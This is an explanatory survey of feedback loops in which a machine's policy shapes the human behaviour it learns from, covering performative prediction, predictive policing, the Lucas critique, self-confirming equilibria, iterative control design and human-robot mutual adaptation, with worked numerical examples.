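# Feedback loops when an AI policy shapes the human behaviour it is learning from

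## How a machine's policy and its model of people come to depend on each other

Many machines learn how to treat people from records of what people have done. A video site learns from clicks what to show next, and a navigation app learns from past trips which road to recommend. Once such a machine is in use, its choices affect what people do and which of their actions are recorded, so the next version learns from data that the last version helped produce. The problem is older than machine learning. A published economic forecast, for example, can change the economy it describes. Much of the recent theory starts from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which gave the name "performative" to predictions that help bring about or prevent what they predict.

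The navigation app shows all the parts of the loop. Drivers' phones send the company data on routes and speeds. The company uses these data to fit a *human model*, an estimate of how people, here drivers, act in each situation. It then chooses a *machine policy*, the rule the app uses to choose its action in each situation, here which road to recommend. When the company deploys this policy, drivers see the recommendations, and their trips supply new data for the next model. The *human response rule* is how drivers actually act in each situation, which the human model estimates.

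An *alternating scheme* repeatedly fits a human model to data gathered under the current policy, then chooses a new policy against that model. Zheng and de Veciana (2019) proposed one in *Modeling and Optimization of Human-Machine Interaction Processes via the Maximum Entropy Principle* and pointed out a difficulty that any such scheme faces. Collecting data on how people respond to a machine requires first choosing some policy for the machine, and a policy that sticks to high-reward actions may never reveal how people respond to the others.

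### Three ways a policy affects the data

In the simplest case, the *coverage effect*, the policy determines the situations in which the machine observes people, but their response rule stays the same. A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a hiring program learns about the skills of only the people the firm hired. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives both examples in a finer taxonomy of five loops, sorted by the part of the decision process that the machine's decision feeds back into.

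The dependence between a policy and its model of people can do damage even if nobody changes their behaviour. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends patrols where past records show the most crime. In its simplest model, one officer covers two areas, visits each with a probability equal to its share of recorded incidents, and records only the crime found on that visit. If visits find crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, in the long run the officer goes only to the 11% area. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the initial records, and the software never learns that the areas are alike. Including incidents reported by residents weakens the effect but does not remove it.

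Uneven coverage need not be this harmful. The policing model counts incidents without adjusting for the number of visits that produced them. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that, for a sufficiently flexible model fitted by least squares, changing how often each kind of case appears does not change the best-fitting model, provided that every kind still appears. Uneven coverage becomes a problem again when some cases disappear or the model is too crude to fit them all. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) illustrates this with a simulated helicopter. Engineers fit a model to flights near the desired path, and the controller they derive from it then flies into regions where the model is poor. Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to collect half of each round's data with the current controller and half with a broad exploration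 scheme, then refit the model to all the data collected so far. They prove that this finds a good controller if some available model fits well and the exploration covers the regions where good controllers fly. The proof assumes that the helicopter's dynamics do not change.

People also react to the machine within a single interaction. A video draws more clicks at the top of the page than further down, and a driver turns onto a side road because the app has just recommended it. The data change because people act differently, but the rule behind their responses may be the same as before. A driver can follow the rule "take the road the app suggests" for years. Zheng and de Veciana include such reactions in their set-up. Each human action may depend on everything that has happened in the interaction so far, including the machine's latest move, but the way it depends on that history stays the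 same.

In *lasting adaptation*, the policies people have encountered change the response rule itself. A reader whose political opinions shift after months of a personalised news feed will respond differently to the same article. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) separates what a system can record about a user from an internal state that the system alters. Its toy model of a bored viewer shows how lasting adaptation differs from a passing reaction. Watch time equals video quality multiplied by attention span, and attention in the next round equals half its present value plus the quality of the current video. After a long run of videos of quality 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality drops to 0.5, watch time falls at once to 1, which is a reaction. It then falls gradually towards 0.5 as attention declines, although the videos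 get no worse. An engineer with only a log of watch times could not tell how much of the fall was reaction and how much was adaptation.

Experiments suggest that even brief use of a machine can affect how people perform once it is gone. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants 12 fraction problems and gave some of them a chatbot that already had the solutions. They then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these, against 74% for those who had worked unaided throughout. Some of that gap may come from the screening, since weak solvers could pass it with the chatbot's help. A second experiment screened everyone on unaided problems beforehand and found a smaller gap, 71% against 77%. Participants who said they had mostly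 asked for the answer did worst, at 65%, but they chose how to use the chatbot, so that comparison does not establish a cause. In both experiments the final problems came only minutes after the help stopped, so the results do not show how long the effect lasts.

A guarantee proved for one kind of influence may not hold for another. Ross and Bagnell's exploration fills gaps in coverage because the helicopter's physics are the same in every round. People adapt to the machine, and observing them in more situations afterward does not show how they acted before they met it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, make the same point about language models, which learn from text by people whom earlier models may already have influenced. Filtering out machine-written text does not remove that influence. They add that there is still too little evidence to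 say how often people let these systems decide for them.

Perdomo and colleagues represent these effects with a *distribution map*, the function from a deployed model or policy to the data that its deployment produces. The map doesn't specify why the data change, but it assumes that the same model produces the same data each time it is deployed. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that people must therefore respond to each model as if it were the first they had met, and that the theory describes them only once their behaviour has settled. Traffic may settle within hours of a change in recommendations. Loan applicants may take years to learn what a new scoring model rewards, so a lender that retrains every month would be fitting models to people who are still adjusting. That case needs a different map, in which new data depend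 on the previous data as well as on the model.

### An assistant that people come to rely on

A small calculation shows how such a loop can behave. An assistant offers an amount of help *q*, and after each round it sets *q* to the level of need it last measured. People would have a need of 0.2 with no assistant, and each unit of help changes their measured need by β, so that

measured need = 0.2 + β*q*.

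A positive β means that people come to rely on help. A negative β describes help that reduces the need for it, as good teaching does. Starting with no help, the assistant goes through these values:

| β | Help in successive rounds | Level at which help equals need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, 0.375, … | 0.4 |
| −1 | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, … | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, … | none |
| 1.5 | 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.95, 1.625, … | −0.4, which has no meaning as help |

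The last column comes from setting *q* = 0.2 + β*q*, which gives *q* = 0.2/(1 − β). Each round multiplies the distance from this value by β. With β = 0.5, the distance halves each round and help approaches 0.4. With β = −1, the distance stays the same size but changes sign each round, so the assistant helps, finds no need, withdraws, and then finds that the need has returned. With β = 1.5, the distance grows without limit. Hardt derives the same recursion for a predictor that a company retrains by least squares, when the outcome is a stable part plus β times the last prediction. Without any correction, retraining settles only if β is between −1 and 1.

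At a level such as 0.4, the human model ("need is 0.4") and the machine policy ("give 0.4") form a *fixed point*, a pair that another round of the scheme leaves unchanged. If doing best means matching help to need, the assistant's choice is also a *best response*, the choice that does best for one party given what the other does. Every prediction the assistant makes at 0.4 is correct, but measured need is twice what it would be without the assistant.

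### Four questions to ask of any such loop

Four questions are easy to confuse: whether a fixed point exists, whether the scheme reaches it, whether the human model is correct at that point, and whether the outcome is good. In the example, they do not all have the same answer.

The existence of a fixed point is often the easiest property to establish. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey, retells an argument from 1954 for a single published forecast. If the outcome stays between 0 and 1 and varies continuously with the forecast, a graph of one against the other must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. The assistant with β = 1.5 has no fixed point only because its help and people's need can grow without limit. If both are capped at 1, there is a fixed point at 1, where people need the maximum help and the machine gives it.

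A fixed point can exist without the assistant reaching it. With β = −1 there is one at 0.1, but the assistant reaches it only if it starts there. General theorems on retraining therefore add a condition on *sensitivity*, a bound on how much the data can change for a given change in the deployed model.

At the fixed point of 0.4, the assistant's model predicts current need perfectly but is wrong about the human response rule. It predicts a need of 0.4 at any level of help, when need without help would be 0.2. Data from the fixed point cannot reveal this error because they contain only one level of help. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. In this case, the earlier rounds contain the missing information, but an assistant that uses only its latest measurement ignores them. Need rose by 0.1 when help rose by 0.2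 in those rounds, so β is 0.5.

The last question depends on two terms from Perdomo and colleagues. A model or policy is *performatively stable* if it is best for the data that its own deployment produces, so that retraining on that data does not change it. It is *performatively optimal* if it is best among all options when each is judged on the data its own deployment would produce. Stability is much easier to check because it requires only one set of data, while optimality requires knowing what would have happened under every alternative.

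If only the match between help and need matters, the assistant's help level of 0.4 is both stable and optimal, since the mismatch is zero. Suppose we also want need to be low, and we score each level of help by the squared mismatch plus 0.2 times the need, with lower scores being better (the weight is arbitrary). Retraining still ends at 0.4, because in each round the assistant treats the need it has measured as fixed and can only match it. The score there is 0.08. Help of 0.2 would reduce need to 0.3, leaving 0.1 unmet, and the score would be 0.07.

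Even when accuracy is the only goal, the stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues imagine a coin whose bias depends on the published forecast. If such a coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and each further point of forecast adds a quarter of a point to the chance, the stable forecast is about 77%, which exactly matches the resulting chance of heads. A forecast of 90% has a lower average squared error, 0.170 against 0.179, even though the coin then lands heads only 80% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing error by changing the outcome "steering", as distinct from learning.

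A model's accuracy is weak evidence that using it leads to good results. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions are always possible when predictions affect outcomes but not the recorded traits of the people concerned. It also constructs a case in which a predictor passes every test of calibration, meaning that outcomes occur as often as it predicts, yet explains none of the variation in them. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example from a hospital. Doctors use a survival model to reserve radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it are those it would have helped. They die sooner, as the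 model predicted, and its ranking of patients looks more accurate than before. The paper's simulations produce the same pattern without extreme assumptions. Conversely, a model that directs effective treatment to high-risk patients can look less accurate afterwards because the treatment worked.

Rehabilitation robots are a real counterpart to the assistant. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) describes a robot that modelled each stroke patient's weakness from errors in reaching movements and supplied the missing force. Patients let it take over most of the work of lifting the arm. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* (Reinkensmeyer, 2026) calls this slacking, an automatic and slow reduction in effort when movement error is small. A controller that responds only to error does not reduce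 its help once the error is zero. The engineers therefore added a "forgetting" term that cuts the robot's force whenever error is small, so that it would give slightly less help than the measured need. Patients put in more effort, and their movements became only slightly less accurate. It is less clear whether they also recovered more, because the 2009 review found little clinical evidence comparing control strategies.

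## The same loop in economics and control engineering before 2000

Economists encountered this loop with a government in place of the AI. By the 1970s, they were fitting equations for how firms and households behave to past data, and governments consulted those equations when choosing taxes, spending and inflation. The equations served as the model of human behaviour.

### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), wrote the standard method as one equation:

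*y*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*y*ₜ, *x*ₜ, θ, *e*ₜ).

Here *y* is the state of the economy, *x* is what the government sets, *e* is random shocks, and θ is a list of numbers describing behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and then simulated the economy under other choices of *x*. These simulations are right only if θ stays the same when policy changes. Lucas argued that it generally does not, because people base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy changes the decisions that θ summarises.

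Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and a firm pays 14% interest. These are his rates, with other taxes left out. After a year, the firm has spent $114 including interest and has a machine worth $85, so the year's use costs $29.

Now the government offers a 10% credit, so the firm pays $90, or $102.60 with interest. If the firm expects the credit to be permanent, it expects the used machine to be worth only $76.50, because next year's buyers can also get new ones at a discount. The year's use then costs $26.10, which is $2.90 less than before. If the firm expects the credit to end within the year, it expects the used machine to be worth the full $85, and the year's use costs only $17.60.

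When credits come and go, firms also have a reason to wait for the next one. If there is no credit now but a one-in-five chance of one next year, the used machine's expected value is $83.30, and the year's use costs $30.70. Introducing a one-year credit then cuts the cost by $13.10, about 4.5 times the saving from a permanent credit. In Lucas's model, investment rises in proportion to this saving. The best existing estimates, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every credit as permanent, so they would understate the effect of a temporary one by a factor of about 4.5. Lucas thought the factor would be somewhat smaller if firms took longer than a year to adjust.

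A 10% credit therefore has no single effect, because the firms' response rule (how much they buy when they see such a credit) depends on the policy that produces the credits. This is lasting adaptation, but it comes from expectations rather than habit, so it can begin as soon as firms understand the new policy.

Frequent refitting does not solve the problem. Lucas noted that forecasters regularly revised their equations in response to recent errors, and that their short-term forecasts were good. Those forecasts showed that the equations could track the economy under existing policies, but gave no evidence about untried ones. He proposed estimating θ as a function of the government's policy rule, an idea similar to the later distribution map. He thought this would work only for rules that people know and understand, since otherwise economists cannot tell what people expect.

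### Beliefs that fit all the evidence

A government at least discovers this kind of error when it acts on it. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives the example of a ruler who taxes a peasant's corn. The peasant can eat the seed, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. The ruler takes 1 in peacetime and all 4 in wartime. War comes half the time, so planting leaves the peasant 1.5 on average, and the peasant plants. An adviser sees in the records that low taxes raise 1 and high taxes raise 4, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then eats the seed, and revenue falls from an average of 2.5 to nothing.

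The opposite error can last much longer. A government that wrongly expects a good policy to fail will not try it, so it never collects the data that would correct its belief. Levine and Fudenberg (1993) named this situation in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each party's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens while all parties follow their strategies. Their beliefs about what would follow an action that nobody takes can still be wrong.

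Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a simplified version of a model by Alberto Alesina and George-Marios Angeletos. A government chooses high or low redistribution of income, and a citizen then decides whether to invest. Investing costs 1 and returns 2, and luck adds another 1 on average. Under low redistribution the citizen keeps everything, so they invest, and their income after the cost averages 2. Under high redistribution the citizen receives 1 whether or not they invest, so they don't. The government's payoff is the citizen's income, plus 0.5 for fairness if redistribution is high.

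| Policy | What the government expects | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| High redistribution | No investment, value 1.5 | No investment, value 1.5 |
| Low redistribution | No investment, value 1 | Investment, value 2 |

The government keeps redistribution high, and every year it sees that nobody invests and that differences in income before tax come from luck, as it believed. More data from the same policy will never correct the second row.

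A decision-maker can escape the loop by experimenting, but may have no reason to. Fudenberg and Levine simulate a choice between a familiar policy and an untried one, with each period's payoff counting 90% as much as the one before. If the new policy's payoff is 0.5 higher than the old one's but the decision-maker expects it to be 0.5 lower, experimenting is never worthwhile. If the decision-maker expects it to be only 0.2 lower and it is actually 0.9 higher, experimenting is worthwhile and usually succeeds.

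A small experiment can also mislead. In another of their examples, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one government refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other country. Judging by the records, a country without monopolies gets no investment. But if both refused, the investor would still invest in both, and their total welfare would be higher than it is now.

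Laboratory bargaining experiments give some idea of what such ignorance costs. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Fudenberg and Levine report that proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing which offers others would accept as responders lost by knowingly turning money down. Subjects typically played only about ten rounds, so they had little time to learn which offers others would accept.

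### A government that keeps re-estimating its model

The best-known economic study of the whole loop concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Economists found this pattern in American data in 1960, and many recommended accepting more inflation to reduce unemployment. Inflation rose, but average unemployment did not fall. *The conquest of American inflation* (Sargent and Söderström, 2000) summarises a 1999 book in which Thomas Sargent modelled a government that repeatedly fits a Phillips curve to its data and then chooses the inflation rate that looks best according to that curve.

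In Sargent's model, only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, an online economics lecture, works through a case in which

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation) + chance,

with all rates in per cent. The government wants to minimise unemployment squared plus inflation squared. The curve it fits has the form "unemployment = *a* − *b* × inflation", with no term for expectations.

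Suppose that its first data come from a time when people expected no inflation, that it refits the curve to only the latest data, and that people correctly anticipate the average inflation each policy will produce. The lecture's formulas then give these results:

| Round | Fitted curve | Inflation chosen | Unemployment the government expects | Average unemployment it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 − inflation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
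| 2 | 7.5 − inflation | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 3 | 8.75 − inflation | 4.38 | 4.38 | 5 |
| Limit | 10 − inflation | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In each round, people expect the inflation, so it does not reduce unemployment. The government concludes that the curve has shifted and chooses more inflation to offset it. Inflation settles at 5%, where the government's predictions are finally correct. The government's loss is then 25 + 25 = 50. With no inflation, unemployment would still be 5% and the loss would be 25.

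At this fixed point, the fitted curve has the right slope for surprise inflation. Actual inflation differs from the government's target by small random amounts that nobody can foresee, and each extra point of surprise inflation does lower unemployment by one point. The government's one mistake is to treat *a* as a constant, although it includes expected inflation and would fall if the government aimed for lower inflation. The government cannot learn this from the random variation, because it needs to know the effect of a policy that people anticipate, and the variation shows only the effect of inflation that they do not.

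The fixed point also depends on the statistical method. If the government predicts inflation from unemployment and then solves the equation for unemployment, it overestimates how much unemployment falls with each point of inflation. In the lecture's example, the government believes the fall is two points rather than one, and inflation settles at 10%, with unemployment again at 5%.

A government that weights all past data equally typically converges to such a point. Sargent and Söderström instead simulate a government that gives recent data more weight because it suspects that the economy is changing. Over 1,000 periods, inflation starts near 5%, drops almost to zero, stays there for a long time, and then drifts back up before dropping again. The drop begins when a chance run of shocks makes inflation look less effective at reducing unemployment. The government lowers inflation, people come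 to expect lower inflation, and the new data make inflation look even less effective. Once inflation is low, the government gradually rediscovers that surprise inflation reduces unemployment and starts to raise inflation again.

It is less clear that this explains what happened in the United States. When Sargent and Söderström fed historical data into the model, both versions fitted actual inflation badly, and their recommended rates for the 1970s were much lower than the actual ones. They count this in the model's favour, because policy based on the fitted curves would have aimed to bring inflation down. But this is better evidence that the method would have led to sound policy than that policymakers were using it. Sargent, Williams and Zha later used a more detailed model of learning in *Shocks and Government Beliefs* (2006). In their account, an authority that believed its coefficients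 were constant would settle into a self-confirming equilibrium, which by itself explains neither the rise nor the fall in inflation.

Sargent and Noah Williams have since applied the idea to the Federal Reserve's slow response to inflation in 2021. QuantEcon's *The Lost Conquest* explains that when a central bank acts promptly against inflation for years, inflation can come to look short-lived and only weakly related to the state of the economy, and a bank that believes this sees little need to act promptly. In the lecture's reconstruction, a bank with the beliefs of 2000 would have raised rates sharply in 2021. The reconstructed rates have a correlation of 0.95 with actual rates since 1991, but this is weak support because the formula takes the previous quarter's actual rate as an input and penalises large changes from it, which would keep the two series close in any case.

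### Models fitted under the current controller

Control engineers in the 1990s set up the same loop deliberately. A controller for a chemical plant might adjust the heating in response to temperature readings. To design one, engineers usually need a model of the plant, and they often have to collect data for the model while an existing controller is running. In *iterative identification and control*, they alternate between refitting the model to this data and redesigning the controller. *Iterative Weighted Least-squares Identification and Weighted LQG Control Design* (Zang, Bitmead and Gevers, 1995) describes a version in which both steps use objectives related to the performance of the final system.

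This is a coverage effect, because the fitted model depends on the controller even though the plant does not change. A controller that makes only slow adjustments produces little information about how the plant reacts to fast ones. As with the simulated helicopter, a simple model fitted under one controller may also be inaccurate in the conditions that another creates. Gevers observed in *Connecting identification and robust control* that adaptive control researchers had paid little attention to this effect.

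Iterating was supposed to turn the dependence into an advantage. According to lecture slides from Automatic Control, Linköping, models "may be bad" as long as they are reliable at the frequencies that matter for control. Data gathered under a good controller should help the engineer fit a model that is accurate where a good controller needs it. *For Model-based Control Design, Closed-loop Identification Gives Better Performance* (Hjalmarsson, Gevers and De Bruyne, 1996) supports this for cases where the model can represent the plant exactly. It found that the best controllers in those cases come from data gathered with a controller in operation.

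The guarantee fails with simpler models. Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers (1995) showed in *Optimality and sub-optimality of iterative identification and control design schemes* that such schemes need not converge even to a local minimum of the cost function, meaning a setting that no small change would improve.

A heater shows the reason in simplified form. Sunshine alone keeps a room 1 degree warmer than outdoors, and each unit of power adds 1 degree. The engineer wants the room 3 degrees warmer than outdoors, but also wants to limit power, and so minimises the squared temperature error plus the squared power. The best setting is 1 unit, which makes the room 2 degrees warmer and gives a total of 1 + 1 = 2. But suppose the engineer's model leaves out the sun and assumes that warmth is proportional to power. At 1 unit, the engineer measures 2 degrees and concludes that every unit adds 2.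 Under that model, the best setting is 1.2. The room is then 2.2 degrees warmer, so the refitted model has each unit adding 1.83 degrees, and the recommended setting rises to 1.26.

The process starts at the best setting but moves away from it, settling at about 1.28 units with a cost of 2.16. There, the model's predicted temperature is correct for the current power, but its predicted effect of changing the power is too large. If power were free, the scheme would settle at the correct 2 units, where the room is exactly 3 degrees warmer. This fits an exception that Hjalmarsson and colleagues identified in 1995. Without noise, alternating is essentially equivalent to minimising the cost directly if the system's output perfectly matches the desired output.

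Hjalmarsson, Gevers and colleagues (1998) wrote that engineers had reported industrial successes with these schemes, but that the schemes had diverged in some cases.

### Measuring the slope of the real cost

By then, Hjalmarsson, Gunnarsson and Gevers had proposed a method that needs no model, in *A convergent iterative restricted complexity control design scheme* (1994). The method, which became known as *iterative feedback tuning*, estimates how the real cost would change with a small change in each of the controller's settings (the gradient), and moves the settings in the direction that lowers the cost. In the heater example, an engineer using 1.28 units of power would try slightly less and find that the cost fell.

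A real controller has several settings, and trying a change in each would take many noisy experiments. Iterative feedback tuning needs only two or three runs, however many settings there are. For a controller *C* that acts on the difference between a target *r* and the measured output *y*, the effect of a setting ρ on the output is

∂*y*/∂ρ = (1/*C*)(∂*C*/∂ρ) × *T*(*r* − *y*),

where *T* stands for the response of the whole system, plant and controller together, to its target. The engineer knows *C* but not *T*, which depends on the unknown plant. However, *T*(*r* − *y*) is the output that the system produces when its target is *r* − *y*. The engineer therefore runs the system normally, records the error *r* − *y*, and uses that recording as the target in a second run. The output of the second run, apart from noise, supplies the missing term. Controllers that process the target and the measurement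 separately need a third run under normal conditions. Its noise is independent of the first run's, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased.

The 1998 article gives a theorem that the controller's settings converge to points where the gradient of the real cost is zero. The theorem assumes that the plant is linear and does not change over time, the noise is bounded and has the same statistics in every experiment, the system remains stable throughout, and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. It holds even when the controller is much simpler than the plant, the case in which the alternating schemes failed. It does not guarantee the best controller overall, because the gradient can also be zero at a minimum that is only local.

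The chemical company Solvay tried the method on controllers already in use. Six rounds of tuning reduced the error in controlling a distillation column's temperature by 70%. Across several applications, two to six rounds typically cut the variance by 25% to 87%. These figures compare the new settings with the old ones, which were often poor in the process industry. They don't show how the method compares with an alternating scheme on the same equipment.

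Sargent's government could in principle measure its real cost in a similar way, by announcing lower inflation, waiting for expectations to adjust, and comparing the results. In the example above, it would find that unemployment stayed at 5% and the total cost fell. It has to wait because the theorem assumes a plant that responds the same way in every run, and people who are still adjusting to the last policy do not. Later gradient methods for policy-dependent environments also have to handle this problem.

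## Robots and human partners who adapt to each other, from 2013

People who work beside a robot also keep adjusting their behaviour, because they learn about the robot while it collects data on them. Robotics researchers took up this problem in the 2010s, first by having people and robots train together and later by trying to model how the person would change.

### Training by swapping roles

Members of human teams sometimes cross-train, taking over each other's jobs for a while to learn what to expect from one another. *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) adapts this practice to a person and a robot, who alternate roles. In the task, the person places screws in three positions and the robot drills them. Some people like to place every screw before any drilling starts, while others want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is placed.

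The robot's program keeps two tables. One is the human model, which gives the probability of each thing the person might do next, for every state of the workbench and every robot action. The other gives each robot action a score in each state, as an estimate of what the person wants the robot to do. A round of training updates both:

1. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills according to its current policy. The program counts what the person does and adjusts the probabilities.
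2. In the rotation phase, the person drills and the robot places screws, drawing its actions from the human model. Whenever the person drills a screw, the program adds a fixed amount to the score of that action in that state.

The program then computes the policy with the highest total score, given the human model, and the next round begins. The forward phase alone would be the ordinary loop, but the rotation phase adds evidence about robot actions that the current policy would never take. Nikolaidis and Shah did not prove that the rounds converge. Their program stops after a set number of rounds or when it meets a chosen criterion.

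The researchers tested the method on 36 people at MIT. Each participant first described how they would like to do the task, and the researchers gave the robot a starting policy that clearly differed from that preference. One group cross-trained with a virtual robot. The other group always placed the screws and rated each robot action as good, neutral or bad, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned from the ratings. Everyone then did the task with a real industrial robot.

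After training, 96% of the robot's drilling actions matched what the cross-trained participants wanted, against 75% in the other group. The researchers measured teamwork among the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while the robot drilled the last one. Cross-trained participants moved at the same time as the robot for 5.4 seconds, against 3.2 in the other group, and waited 7.2 seconds for it, against 10.2. (The paper reports this as 41% less waiting, but the reduction is 29%.) They also rated the robot more trustworthy, at 4.05 against 3.00 on a five-point scale.

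Swapping roles may not have caused these differences. Cross-trained participants showed the robot what to do, while the others could only rate what it did, so the demonstrations alone might explain the gap. Eight of the 36 participants changed their preferred way of working during training, and the researchers excluded them when measuring how much the robot's uncertainty about people had fallen.

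Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) later found a weakness in cross-training, reported in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*. They used data from 18 people who had done the screw task to simulate partners who sometimes placed a random screw instead of the one the real participant had placed. The cross-trained policy did well when the simulated partner kept to the demonstrated order, but did worse the more often the partner departed from it. This is a coverage effect, because cross-training adjusts scores only in states that come up during training, and one unexpected screw can lead to a state that never did. The researchers had to simulate the departures because the real participants nearly always repeated what they had demonstrated.

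To address this, they pooled data across people. A clustering algorithm sorted 54 demonstrations into those from "safe" people, who wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in, and those from "efficient" people, who wanted it to drill at once. The robot learned each type's scores from all the demonstrations of that type, then estimated which type a new partner belonged to. Its performance did not fall as departures became more common. However, the simulated partners changed their actions but not their preferences, so the test gives little information about people whose preferences change.

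### Partners who may switch to the robot's plan

Cross-training aims to give people what they already want, which is a poor aim if the robot has information that they lack. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017) describes a second group of models in which the robot acts as an equal partner. It has its own goal and plans for how its actions will affect what the person does next.

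*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, by Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, presents the bounded-memory adaptation model. In the paper's example, a person and a robot are carrying a table out of a room. If they turn it one way, the robot faces the door and its sensors can detect the exit. The person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn it the other way. If the two push in opposite directions, the table does not move.

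In the model, people look back over only the last few steps (three in the main experiment) to see which plan the robot has been following. They switch to that plan with probability α and otherwise keep their own. Each person has a fixed α, called their adaptability, which the robot has to estimate.

If α could be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the robot starts by treating these as equally likely, the estimated chance that the person will switch is 50%. If the robot has shown its plan and the person refuses to follow it, the program multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α and rescales. The five probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0%, and the estimated chance of a switch falls to 25%. A second refusal brings it down to 17%. As the estimate falls, the robot gains less by insisting, and with a stubborn partner it ends up following the person's plan.

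Sixty-nine people, all of whom had first chosen the worse direction, did a simulated version of the task online. Of those who worked with the robot that estimated adaptability, 57% eventually turned the table the better way, compared with 26% of those who had cross-trained. A third robot always pushed the better way. Everyone eventually went along with it because they could not otherwise finish, but they rated it less trustworthy than the robot that estimated adaptability. The 57% and 26% show how often each method changed people's plans, but cross-training does not aim to change them, since a cross-trained robot is supposed to do what the person prefers.

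An earlier pilot with 30 people used a model with a memory of only one step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot switched plans back and forth, like two pedestrians who keep stepping to the same side. When a person returned to their original plan, which the robot had just adopted, the program counted this as adapting to the robot. It therefore overestimated α and pushed harder for the robot's plan with someone who was not going to give way.

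People in this model react to the robot according to a fixed rule, which allows the robot to plan ahead. If people became more stubborn each time they gave way, α would change and past observations would predict it poorly.

### Showing people what the robot can do

People also change because they learn what a robot is capable of. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a person and a robot clearing a table together. The robot might knock a bin off the table as it reaches for the nearest bottle, and it cannot lift the far bottle while that is full of water. The person knows neither fact. The payoff is the number of objects that end up in the bins:

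| Robot's action | Person clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also moves a bin and empties the far bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The robot has this table from the start. The person begins by just clearing cups. Each time the robot tries an action, the person learns the best response to it with probability α, but learns nothing about the other actions. The researchers call this partial adaptation. They set α at 0.9 in advance and had each pair play three rounds. The robot's options then have these expected payoffs:

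| Robot's plan | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle every time | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Nearest bottle every time | 1 | 2.8 | 2.98 | 6.78 |
| Both bottles every time | 0 | 3.6 | 3.96 | 7.56 |
| Nearest bottle once, then both | 1 | 0 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

In the best plan, the robot starts by deliberately failing to lift the full bottle, because the person has to see that it can't. The researchers compared this with a robot whose model assumes complete adaptation, meaning that people who learn anything from one action learn about all of them. That robot chooses the last plan in the table, which seems to be worth 8.56 under its assumption. If people learn only about the action they have seen, that plan is the worst of the four.

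The experiment used a real robot and 60 people. In one version, the robot had to infer from people's actions whether they had learned, and the partial-adaptation model earned 42% more than the complete-adaptation model. In the other version, the experimenter asked people what they had learned and told the robot, and the advantage was 52%. In the first version, six of the ten participants who worked with the complete-adaptation robot left the bottle full in round 2, as the partial model would predict. The other four emptied it without having seen the robot fail, and two of them said they did so because they had time. The partial model also overestimated how quickly people would learn, since only 73% of its participants had learned by round 2, although all of them had by round 3.

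If the robot can observe whether the person has learned, a simple algorithm finds the best plan in time proportional to the number of actions multiplied by the number of rounds. The algorithm is fast because a lesson helps in every remaining round, so any lesson worth giving should come early, and once the person has learned from an action, the robot should repeat that action to the end. If the robot cannot observe learning, the number of situations to consider triples with each extra action.

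### When only the person knows the goal

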